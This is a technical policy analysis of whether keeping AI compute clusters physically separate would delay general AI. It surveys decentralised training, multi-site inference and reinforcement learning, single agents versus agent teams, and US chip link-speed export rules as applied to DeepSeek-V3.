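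The thousandfold gap is a poor measure of how much separation would slow AI development. Companies with large budgets build data centres because these are more efficient, which leaves pooled training to small firms and volunteers. If large clusters didn't exist, more of the world's AI chips might become available for pooling. The remaining slowdown would then depend on how well the methods worked with thousands of participants, which no training run has tested.

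### The developers' case for faster growth

Developers of pooled training mostly accept that they are short of chips, but they expect to solve this by paying contributors. Long contrasts Bitcoin's paid miners with the volunteers of Folding@home, whose computers peaked at about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024. Jaghouar and colleagues similarly point out that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and they think pooled training with the right incentives could exceed any centralised facility.

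Long also argues that idle time matters less when the chips have other uses. A home computer that trains a model for half the day still adds to the total, and its owner bought it for other uses anyway. Scattered machines need no industrial cooling, which Long puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating costs, and they can use small, cheap sources of power such as landfill gas. A network could cover its costs with modest specialised models while it grew. These are reasons to expect cheaper computing, but they don't show that enough owners would pool their chips rather than rent them out for something else.

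To make contributing worthwhile, Avraham and colleagues propose that the network charge for use of the model and pay those who trained it. This could work in principle because no participant in a pipeline ever holds the whole model. They also expect the technical side to get easier as models grow. Between their 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, the width grew 2.5-fold but the compressed message for each token grew only 1.3-fold. They caution that two models are too few to establish a scaling law. Reinforcement learning may suit pooled computing even better. Prime Intellect reports in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) that it used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model across a network open to anyone.

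Payment can also cause disputes. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor and accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping control over a supposedly decentralised system, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that the company said Steeves had suspended its token payments, and that he denied being able to do so.

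Two weeks later, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a model about fourteen times the size of Covenant-72B on the same part of the network. If every parameter were active for every token and the model were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the run would require 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed implied by Covenant-72B's settings, it would take nearly 50 years, so the plan depends on attracting far more chips or using a much sparser model. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated AI, still listed frontier-scale training as one of the few parts of the field with no working alternative.

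## Running one model across distant sites

Running a model requires moving far less data between chips than training it does, so bandwidth rarely stops a developer from running one across several sites. Latency is the bigger obstacle, because the model must finish each token before starting the next.

### How a model produces a token

Inference has two phases, which *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) calls prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt at once, and its speed depends on how fast the chips can do arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and its speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can fetch numbers from memory.

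Some of those numbers belong to the key-value cache, a record that each layer keeps of all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. The cache grows with the conversation, but each layer uses only its own part, which can stay at the site that runs that layer.

In a pipeline across several sites, each site sends the next a single list of numbers for the newest token. The last site chooses the next token and sends it back to the first, which must wait for it before starting again. For a model as wide as GPT-3, the list is 24 KB, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). For Llama 3.1 405B, it is 33 KB.

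### Two ways to split the model

If a model runs across four sites in a ring, each 10 milliseconds (about 2,000 km of fibre) from the next, every token spends 40 milliseconds in transit. A single answer therefore can't appear faster than 25 tokens per second, even if the computing takes no time. At that speed, a model of Llama's width sends only 6.6 Mb/s over each link, about a ninth of what a home connection can upload.

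Tensor parallelism is much slower over long distances. Generating a token needs no backward pass, so a model with 100 layers makes 200 exchanges instead of the 400 in training. Each exchange takes 5 milliseconds over 1,000 km, so every token takes at least a second.

The difference matters most for models that reason at length before answering. Generating 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 67 minutes in the four-site pipeline and at least 28 hours with tensor parallelism over 1,000 km.

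Inside a cluster, tensor parallelism usually speeds up a single answer more than pipeline parallelism does. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, attribute this to tensor parallelism having no pipeline "bubbles", the periods when one stage waits for another. Developers can therefore use tensor parallelism within each site and pipeline parallelism between sites.

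### Many users at once

While one user's token is travelling, the chips can work on someone else's. Suppose each of the four sites needs 10 milliseconds of computing per token. If travel between them adds a total of 40 milliseconds, a token takes 80 milliseconds to complete the circuit, and each site is busy for an eighth of that time. If eight groups of requests circulate at once, every site is always busy.

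If the same chips were in one building, with negligible travel time, a token would take 40 milliseconds and four groups would be enough to keep all the chips busy. Total output would be the same, but each user would get 25 tokens per second in the single building, compared with 12.5 across the four sites. The distant sites would also need memory for twice as many conversations at once, because each conversation would take twice as long.

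Serving more users at once can restore total output, because different users' tokens don't depend on one another, but it can't speed up a single chain of reasoning, in which each token depends on the one before it.

### Measurements over long links

The earliest large demonstration was Petals, a system that let volunteers run a model together over the internet. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) used it to run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The table gives the speed of a single answer in tokens per second and the delays as round-trip times.

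| Servers | 1 Gb/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mb/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mb/s, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 physical servers | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 12 virtual servers | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.57 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made almost no difference. With three servers, the longer delay added 0.21 seconds per token, close to the 0.2 seconds that four one-way trips should take: from the user to the first server, twice between servers, and back to the user. With 12 servers there were more trips, and the speed fell by more than half. On 14 real servers in Europe and North America, BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens per second.

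Those 14 servers could also process 179 tokens per second in large batches, but that figure is for text that already existed, so it is weak evidence of how fast they could write answers for many users. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* reports a more relevant test, on ten servers with fast links. One user got 1.65 tokens per second, while ten simultaneous users got 1.17 each, a combined rate about seven times as high.

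Petals was slow partly because of its hardware and software. BLOOM reached only 2.46 tokens per second on three chips, even with fast links inside one machine. Recent systems are faster but follow the same pattern.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system that ran the first two and last two layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on a local chip and the rest in the cloud. Each token required sending about 8 KB each way. With a round trip of 85 milliseconds, the theoretical maximum was just under 12 tokens per second, and the system reached about 8. A 12-billion-parameter model ran at nearly the same speed, which is consistent with most of the time being spent waiting for the network.

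Cunningham also found that physical distance can be a poor guide to latency. Two cloud providers offered chips in Texas, but one routed its traffic through Virginia, which raised the round-trip time from 80–100 milliseconds to 200–400.

The best recent measurements for total output come from Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. They ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three chips, generating 32 answers at a time. Communication took 17.8% of the time when the chips were inside a data centre and 56.6% when they were spread across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

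Their own software offsets some of this delay by dividing the 32 requests into smaller groups, so that a chip can start on the next group while the previous one's results are being sent, and by compressing those results without losing information. When they cut the bandwidth between the chips from 45 Gb/s to 20 Mb/s, a factor of more than 2,000, total output fell only from 117 to 67 tokens per second. That test did not include the latency of real distance. With chips in California, New Jersey and Canada, the system produced 108 tokens per second in total, or about 3.4 for each answer. Chen and colleagues recommend it for work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing large sets of documents.

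Other designers try to avoid long links altogether. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler for chips scattered across regions. The scheduler keeps each replica of the model inside one region and divides it into as few stages as possible, because the delay from an extra stage usually outweighs the computing power it adds.

### Guessing several tokens at a time

Speculative decoding can raise the speed limit on a single answer. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Each trip round the sites can then yield several tokens. If it yields four, the limit for the four-site pipeline rises from 25 to 100 tokens per second.

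Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, express the saving in a formula. With N machines, a delay of t₁ between neighbours and t₀ of computing per token, k tokens normally take

k × (t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁)

If one trip is enough to check all k tokens, they take

k × t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁

The formula leaves out the last trip back to the first machine, but k tokens still share the delay of one. In the tests, the large model accepted about four tokens per round, and answers appeared up to 2.6 times as fast. The machines were connected by 100 Gb/s data-centre links, though, so the tests didn't measure the benefit over a long distance.

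Cunningham's system did use a long link, but its speed rose much less, from about 8 tokens per second to about 9. It took its guesses from short phrases in the large model's own earlier attempts instead of from a separate model. The large model accepted only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per step on average.

Guessing also increases traffic, because every candidate token has to cross every link. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 32 answers in progress, it raised total output from 104 to 117 tokens per second at 45 Gb/s but lowered it from 95 to 75 at 250 Mb/s. Longer delays justify more guesses. In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026), the best number of guesses rose from 7 on a local network to 10 with 100 milliseconds of delay per hop. Speculative decoding therefore suits systems with few users, good bandwidth and high latency, which is roughly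 the situation of a company with distant data centres.

### Reading the prompt in one place and answering in another

A company can also split prefill from decoding, so that one data centre processes the prompt and sends the key-value cache to another, which generates the answer. Latency hardly matters because the cache crosses the link once per request, whereas a pipeline uses the link for every token. Bandwidth matters more, because the cache is large.

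*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, studies this arrangement with a trillion-parameter model. For a 32,000-token prompt, the cache is about 735 MB. Reading the prompt takes 1.84 seconds, and sending the cache over a 100 Gb/s link would take 0.06 seconds.

In the case study, 32 fast chips in one cluster read the longer half of the prompts, while 64 slower chips in another handled everything else. The link between them carried 13 Gb/s on average. Together, the clusters could serve 54% more requests than a single cluster of 96 slower chips. Because the fast chips cost more, the gain is about 15% when both setups cost the same. Both percentages come from a mathematical model based on measured chip speeds, so results with real traffic could differ.

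Traffic is low because the cache in most of the model's layers stays the same size however long the prompt is. MiniMax-M2.5, which has a more conventional design, would need 3.8 Tb/s to transfer the cache from 512 chips reading prompts of 32,000 tokens. Ring-2.5-1T, which has a newer design, would need 170 Gb/s despite having about four times as many parameters. *KVServe* (2026) reports that the transfer can take up to 66% of the total time on slower cloud links of 5 to 15 Gb/s.

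This arrangement splits a request between sites, but each data centre holds complete replicas of the model, with eight chips per replica, and could handle the whole request alone.

### How much hardware one copy needs

A model doesn't need to run across distant sites if the chips at one site have enough memory for its parameters and key-value caches.

GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 470 GB when stored at about four bits each. In *Running Frontier-Class AI Models Across 8 NVIDIA DGX Spark Nodes*, NVIDIA (2026) ran the model on eight linked desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. The system generated 31 tokens per second for one user. With eight users, it generated 67 in total but only 18 for each. Serving more users at once can therefore raise total output while slowing the output each user gets, even when the computers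 are on the same desk.

A data-centre rack has much more memory. Even if each of the 72 chips in one of NVIDIA's racks had only the 80 GB of an H100, the rack would have 5.8 TB. That is enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters at one byte each and leaves some room for caches. NVIDIA's newer chips have considerably more memory than the H100.

Leading companies don't usually publish the sizes of their models, but even a very large one would fit in one building. The 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's hypothetical training network would take up 144 TB at two bytes per parameter. Not counting caches, that would fill the memory of 1,800 H100s, or 25 racks, which is under 1% of the capacity of the largest data centres.

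The third premise of the separation argument, that running the model needs integrated processing, therefore gives little reason to expect delay. Cutting the links between campuses, or even between large buildings, wouldn't split any copy of the model. Each site could run as many copies as its chips allowed, although under strict separation copies at different sites couldn't work together on a problem.

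Developers would have to split a replica across clusters only if the clusters were very small. Even the 128-chip groups in the proposal that Scher and Thiergart discuss would each have about 10 TB of memory if the chips were H100s, enough for most of the models described here. The proposed 1 Mb/s links would be far too slow for running a larger model across several groups, since each link can carry fewer than four of Llama's 33 KB results per second, for all users combined.

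### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning after pre-training is the easiest part of training to spread across sites because most of its computing is inference. A central cluster, the trainer, sends the model's current weights to other machines, the workers. The workers use the model to attempt tasks and return the attempts with their scores, and the trainer uses these to compute the next update.

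The workers don't need to communicate with one another, and their attempts are small text files, so the weights are the only large files to send. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the workers keep generating attempts with slightly old weights while the new ones are on their way, so a slow link doesn't have to leave any chips idle.

#### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect tested this over the public internet in 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and ran its experiments for two weeks. For every step, the workers made 16 attempts at each of 256 mathematics and programming problems, or 4,096 attempts in total. A trusted cluster did all the updating of the model, but anyone could contribute a worker. Epoch AI puts the number of machines at more than 800.

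Contributors might have saved money by secretly using a smaller model. To prevent this, each worker sent a compact record of the model's internal results along with its attempts, and trusted machines recomputed a random selection. Checking usually took less than a minute, because a model can process a finished answer much faster than it can generate one.

*INTELLECT-2* gives these times for the run with shorter answers:

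| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Sending 62 GB of weights to all workers | 14 minutes |
| Generating and checking enough attempts | 22 minutes |
| Updating the weights | 22 minutes |

A batch of attempts was ready about 36 minutes after the trainer released the weights. By then the trainer had begun its second update since the release, so the attempts came from weights about two steps old. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, attempts from weights up to four steps old improved the model as much as attempts from current weights.

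The workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, partly because they had to make extra attempts to fill the batch after the system discarded some problems. It discarded any problem on which all the attempts got the same score, since the trainer learns from differences between scores.

The improvement was modest. The score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8 and the score on a programming test from 66.1 to 67.8, while a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. QwQ-32B had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less room for gains. Prime Intellect didn't repeat the run in a single data centre, so the evidence that distance didn't harm quality comes from the smaller experiment.

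#### Sending only what changed

Later projects send far less data. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that only about 1% of a model's weights change in a typical step of reinforcement learning. The updates are about a hundredth the size of those in pre-training, so most disappear when the trainer rounds the weights to the 16-bit values that the workers use. The trainer can therefore send only the changed values, and the workers get exactly the same weights as if they had received the whole model.

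For a model with 8 billion parameters, sending only the changed weights cut each transfer by a factor of 79, from 16 GB to about 200 MB. On a 1 Gb/s link, the full model takes 128 seconds to send, and the changes should take less than two. Ruan and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters with machines in as many as four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Training came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. They found that a similarly small share of the weights changed in a 72-billion-parameter model, 1.85%, so the method may well work at larger sizes.

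Other groups report comparable savings. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a live system on the public internet that cut the data sent to workers more than a hundredfold without affecting training. The system in *AReaL-DTE* (2026) can pass sparse weight updates between clusters through shared storage.

Even without this saving, a company can avoid repeatedly sending the same weights over a long link. *TensorHub* (2026) tested a trainer in one data centre with workers in another. Under the older method, every worker fetched the weights over the long link. The new system let workers get them from a neighbour in under half a second, which shortened each training step for a 9-billion-parameter model from 68 to 60 seconds.

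The largest example is Composer 2, a commercial model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the programming-software company Cursor. Its reinforcement learning used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. According to Ruan and colleagues, no single region had enough capacity for the trainer, the workers and the hundreds of thousands of simulated environments used in training. The run also continued when some of these services failed.

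Whether developers choose to spread training across sites still depends on where their chips are. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

Slow links are thus a much smaller obstacle in this phase than in pre-training for a company with several sites or a pool of volunteers. Strict separation would still prevent a cluster from using chips elsewhere to generate attempts. In INTELLECT-2, the workers did about 82% of the computing. At that ratio, a developer with only the trainer's chips would need about five and a half times as long for the same run, unless it made fewer attempts or built a larger cluster.

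## Whether general intelligence needs one tightly connected system

Even a very large model fits in one data centre. Keeping clusters separate would prevent a system from running across several sites, but this would delay AGI only if AGI had to be a single system too big for any one site and smaller models working together could not match it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best at work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do at all. Bostrom was describing systems well beyond AGI, but the distinction also applies to less capable ones. Clusters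 joined by slow links suit the collective form. The premise is that AGI needs the quality form, and that this form needs more tightly connected hardware than one cluster can offer.

### The case for one mind

Some problems can be solved only by considering several facts together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an example that works like a card game. Three players each hold a card marked 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. A player has to see all three cards to know the answer, because seeing only one or two gives no information about it.

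The players could solve this by sending one another a few bits, so the example shows that they need to combine facts, but not that they need fast links. Fast links matter more when nobody knows in advance which facts will be relevant. Suppose two sites each hold a list of a billion eight-byte numbers and want to know whether any number is on both lists. In the worst case, a short summary isn't enough, and one site has to send most of its list. Sending the full 8 GB takes about a minute at 1 Gb/s and 18 hours at 1 Mb/s. A mind that constantly made such comparisons across everything it knew would need tight connections.

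Tran and Kiela make a more general argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026). An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, often using tools. A single agent has the whole context: the question, the evidence and its own earlier reasoning. In a team, an agent may see only the messages that others wrote from that context. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

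information about the answer in the messages ≤ information about the answer in the full context

The single agent could always write itself the same messages the team would send and answer from them, so at its best it does at least as well as the team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "coordination tax" for the loss from compressing a shared context into messages.

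The theorem applies to ideal reasoners. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela point out that a well-organised team of agents can then recover more of the information than a single agent.

Text also carries little information per token. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, calculates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state, the list of numbers that a model holds for one token between layers, has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. When the model picks a token, it discards the other candidates and their probabilities. But a hidden state may hold less useful information than its raw capacity, and messages can be long. At 15 bits per token, 3,000 tokens can carry up to 45,000 bits.

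### Signal delay in brains and in larger minds

Human brains are the one proven example of general intelligence. If every neuron in a brain were connected directly to every other, doubling the number of neurons would roughly quadruple the number of connections. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, explains that larger brains avoid this by connecting each neuron directly to a smaller share of the others. Even so, long-distance wiring takes up over 40% of the neocortex in humans, compared with 6% in hedgehogs.

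Longer fibres also delay signals, so larger brains tend to divide into specialised regions that process much of their information locally. Hofman's model suggests that a primate brain larger than about 3,500 cm³, more than twice the size of a human brain, might integrate information less well despite having more neurons.

In the 1990s Ringo proposed that delay also explains why the two halves of the brain do different jobs. A signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to cross between the temporal lobes on an average-sized fibre, so one half should come to handle urgent tasks by itself. The evidence is mixed. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, by Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues, found that larger human brains have relatively fewer connections between the halves and more within each half, as Ringo predicted. *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*,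 by Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), compared limb preferences in 28 species and confirmed only two of its six predictions. Right-sided animals were more common in species with larger brains, but animals without a preference were not less common.

If the analogy holds, a mind spread across distant clusters would probably consist of specialised parts that exchange little information. It could still be general, because the human brain is built this way. Signals also travel much faster through fibre-optic cable than through nerve fibre. Light in a cable travels 5,000 km in 25 milliseconds, so a signal takes about as long to travel between data centres on opposite coasts of the United States as between a person's temporal lobes.

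But computer chips work much faster than neurons. Hofman cites an estimate that the neocortex can sustain an average of about seven signals per second in each fibre, or one every 140 milliseconds. A delay of 25 milliseconds is short compared with that interval, but a chip that finishes a multiplication in 4.5 microseconds could do more than 5,000 of them during the delay.

The speed of light in fibre therefore limits how often the parts of a very large computing mind can consult one another:

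| Distance between the farthest parts | Most questions and replies per second |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 500,000 |
| 100 km | 1,000 |
| 1,000 km | 100 |
| 5,000 km | 20 |
| 20,000 km | 5 |

A mind 5,000 km wide could coordinate all its parts at roughly a human pace. To think much faster as a whole, it would have to be smaller. Communication delay is therefore a good reason to put a fast mind in one building, but keeping clusters strictly separate would still allow that if the building is large enough.

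### Many copies of one model

Developers can copy a finished mind exactly, which evolution can't do. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count this among the main advantages of digital intelligence. Copies start with the same knowledge, so they have less to explain to one another than human colleagues do. They can later share what they learn as text, recorded experience or gradients.

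Genewein and colleagues expect copies to communicate "with very high bandwidth". A central planner could then hear from every member of a huge group directly, without layers of managers. Copies would have that bandwidth inside a cluster or over good links between data centres. Over slow links they would have to rely on text, which needs very little capacity. At four bytes per token, a copy that writes 50 tokens per second produces 200 bytes per second, so a home connection with a 60 Mb/s upload could carry the writing of 37,500 copies.

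This part of Genewein and colleagues' report is about groups whose members are already AGIs, so it doesn't show that weaker models could together form an AGI. They also leave open whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more than its members could separately. They write that today's groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising, and that friction grows with the size of the group.

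In an August 2025 post on Bank Underground, a blog for Bank of England staff, Gharbawi proposes that AGI could emerge from many interacting agents, each specialised in a narrow task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls such a system a "patchwork" AGI. No single agent in it would be an AGI, but the agents would have complementary skills and might work together like the staff of a company or respond to prices like traders in a market.

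None of Gharbawi's three main examples, ant colonies, the brain and human societies, is a case of general intelligence arising from narrow parts over slow links. Ants coordinate through scent trails and achieve complex feats of engineering, but Gharbawi concedes that systems like these lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence requires. No single neuron is intelligent, but neurons are tightly connected. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex has links to about a thousand others. Societies have built up science through speech and writing, which are very slow channels, but their members were already generally intelligent.

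If text carried too little information, agents could exchange internal results instead. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) describes a method for compressing one model's key-value cache and translating it for another. In early experiments with models that had read different material, the method raised the rate of exactly correct answers by 23% compared with sending text and was 8.5 times as fast. According to Liu, its drawbacks are that it needs access to both models' internals and that people can't read the messages. A company could use it between its own sites, but not under strict separation.

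### Agent teams compared with single agents

A team of agents usually uses more computing than a single agent, so it may do better just by making more attempts. Useful comparisons therefore give both equal resources.

Kim and colleagues did this for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The table gives teams' scores relative to a single agent's.

| Task | Team | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
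| Financial analysis that splits into parts | Led by a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents that consult one another as equals | +9.2% |
| Planning in which each step constrains the next | All the team structures tested | −39% to −70% |

In the planning task, dividing a fixed budget left each agent too little to reason about the whole plan. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of a task, because there was little left to gain and coordination still added overhead. The 45% figure is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in scores. Errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked independently, but only about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed their work.

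Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that require chaining several facts, giving each side the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, single agents answered 39.0% correctly on average, and the main type of team answered 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the team led by 36.4% to 29.0%, but that budget was too small for useful reasoning on either side. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

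Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found that teams of agents scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than a single model that had a similar budget or could answer several times. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among five answers produced without communication was right 74.7% of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time.

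Debate can lower accuracy because agents with the right answer sometimes change their minds. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × 0.3 − accuracy × 0.1

In this simplified model, a round of debate adds 10 points if half the agents are right at the start, but takes away 2 if 80% are right. The break-even point is 75%. Communication therefore helps weak agents more than strong ones, as Kim and colleagues also found.

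Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages can't add information when every agent has read the same material. Messages can add information when agents hold different evidence, but the agents may still fail to use it. In a test called Hidden Profile, which splits the evidence among the agents, debate scored below both random guessing among four options and a placebo in which the messages had mismatched content. This is some of the better evidence for the premise, because the agents could communicate and still failed to combine what they knew. But the result comes from one open-weight model, and both that model and those in the other comparisons are well behind the best of late 2026.

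None of these comparisons varied where the copies ran, but distance would hardly have changed the scores. At 50 tokens per second, an agent takes 20 seconds to write a 1,000-token message, and sending it 5,000 km takes another 25 milliseconds. The teams lost because they divided the context and the budget among their agents. The single agent that beat them is one copy of a model, which fits in one cluster, so the results support tight connection within each copy but give no reason to connect clusters.

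### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Teams have done much better on one very large project. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians had long wanted a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, presents one with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In *FLT* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician behind the Xena blog, who was working on a proof by a more modern route, acknowledged that Anthropic had finished first and described the AI proof as complete.

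*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents and one researcher completed a proof project in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, keeps every proof in its own file, and lets any agent look up which pieces are ready to work on. The agents needed better organisation, which faster network connections wouldn't have provided.

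In a second experiment, 1,000 agents running a newer model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. They used a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first project, so the two runs don't show how much the extra agents helped. Each agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access and shared its work through a code repository and a database. Anthropic had spread the agents out because a single machine ran short of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents.

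Martin doesn't say where the chips that ran the model were, but the method didn't require them to be close together. The 1,000 agents produced about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours, including private reasoning that they never shared. At four bytes per token, that is 8 GB, or an average of 0.6 Mb/s for the whole team. Reading one another's files would add to the traffic, but ordinary links between sites could easily carry it.

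Even if clusters had been kept strictly separate, one large site could have run the whole team of 1,000 agents. If each copy of the model used 128 chips and served only ten agents at a time, the team would need 12,800 chips, about 4% of the number in the largest data centres.

The task suited a team unusually well because mathematicians had already found the argument, the work divided into thousands of small statements, and Lean caught errors much as a coordinator did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The project is strong evidence that copies linked by little more than text can complete very long intellectual work, but it provides little evidence that they could find an idea that no single copy could find.

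### Evidence that would support the premise

A capability that appears only in a model too large for any single cluster would support the premise. To look for one, researchers could train models of increasing size and compare the largest with teams of smaller models that have the same total computing power and can exchange unlimited text. The largest model would have to show an ability that no team came close to, however well organised. A sudden jump on one benchmark wouldn't be enough, since Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent jumps may be artefacts of how researchers measure ability.

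The model size at which the ability appeared would matter as much as the ability itself. A data centre with 300,000 H100s has 24 million GB of chip memory, enough to hold 12,000 trillion parameters at two bytes each. Training a model of that size by the Chinchilla rule would take about 1.7 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That is 35 million times as much as Grok 4 took and over 800 times the most that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought anyone could complete in three months. With data centres this large, developers would reach the limits on training long before a model became too big to fit in one.

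A group of 128 H100s could hold a model of only about 5 trillion parameters, which would take roughly six times the computation used to train Grok 4. If some essential ability first appeared at 10 trillion parameters, the premise would hold for clusters of 128 H100s but fail for the largest data centres.

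## Rules that limit links or cluster size

No company that could afford more chips would choose to keep them in groups of 128, so clusters that small would exist only if governments required them, and no government has. But for about a year the United States limited the link speed of the AI chips that companies could sell to China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a well-documented model on the slower chips. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on restricted links, although it concerns links inside one cluster rather than between clusters.

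### The American limit on chip links

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for the sale of advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse most applications. The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the export-control office of the Commerce Department, covered a chip only if it reached both of these thresholds:

data rate to and from other chips, both directions added together ≥ 600 GB/s

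trillions of operations per second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800 on the second test. The rules' stated aim was to hold back China's military modernisation, not to delay AGI. Fortune (2023) explained that the White House included link speed because chips with fast links are uniquely suited to working together in data centres and supercomputers.

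NVIDIA designed new versions of its chips for the Chinese market. Euronews (2022) reported that the first, the A800, had 400 GB/s links, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100. NVIDIA followed it with the H800, a version of the H100 with links cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

| Chip | Link speed | Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
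| A800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |

The H800 lost some speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI. DeepSeek's published figures imply that the chip peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. That speed gives it a score of about 15,800 on the second test, more than three times the threshold, so only its slower links kept the H800 outside the rule.

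### How DeepSeek trained V3 on the slower chips

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model in a single cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, with eight in each server. A chip could send about 160 GB/s to others in its server and 50 GB/s to chips in other servers.

DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism during training because it relies most heavily on the links that NVIDIA had slowed. Tensor parallelism also spreads a model's memory needs over several chips, so the engineers had to save memory in other ways. For example, they had the chips recalculate some intermediate results instead of storing them.

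The engineers also changed the model itself. V3 is a mixture of experts, and each of its expert layers sends every token to eight of 256 experts. If those eight sat on eight different servers, a chip would have to send the same token over the slower network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token's experts to at most four servers. Each server received one copy and passed it to the right chips over its faster internal links. Sending the tokens as 8-bit instead of 16-bit values halved the outgoing traffic again.

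Even so, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing, so DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe. It feeds pieces of a batch into the pipeline from both ends and lets each chip compute on one piece while it exchanges data for another. Nearly all of the communication then happened during computation. DualPipe required each chip to devote up to 20 of its 132 processing units to moving data, and the cluster had to store two copies of the parameters.

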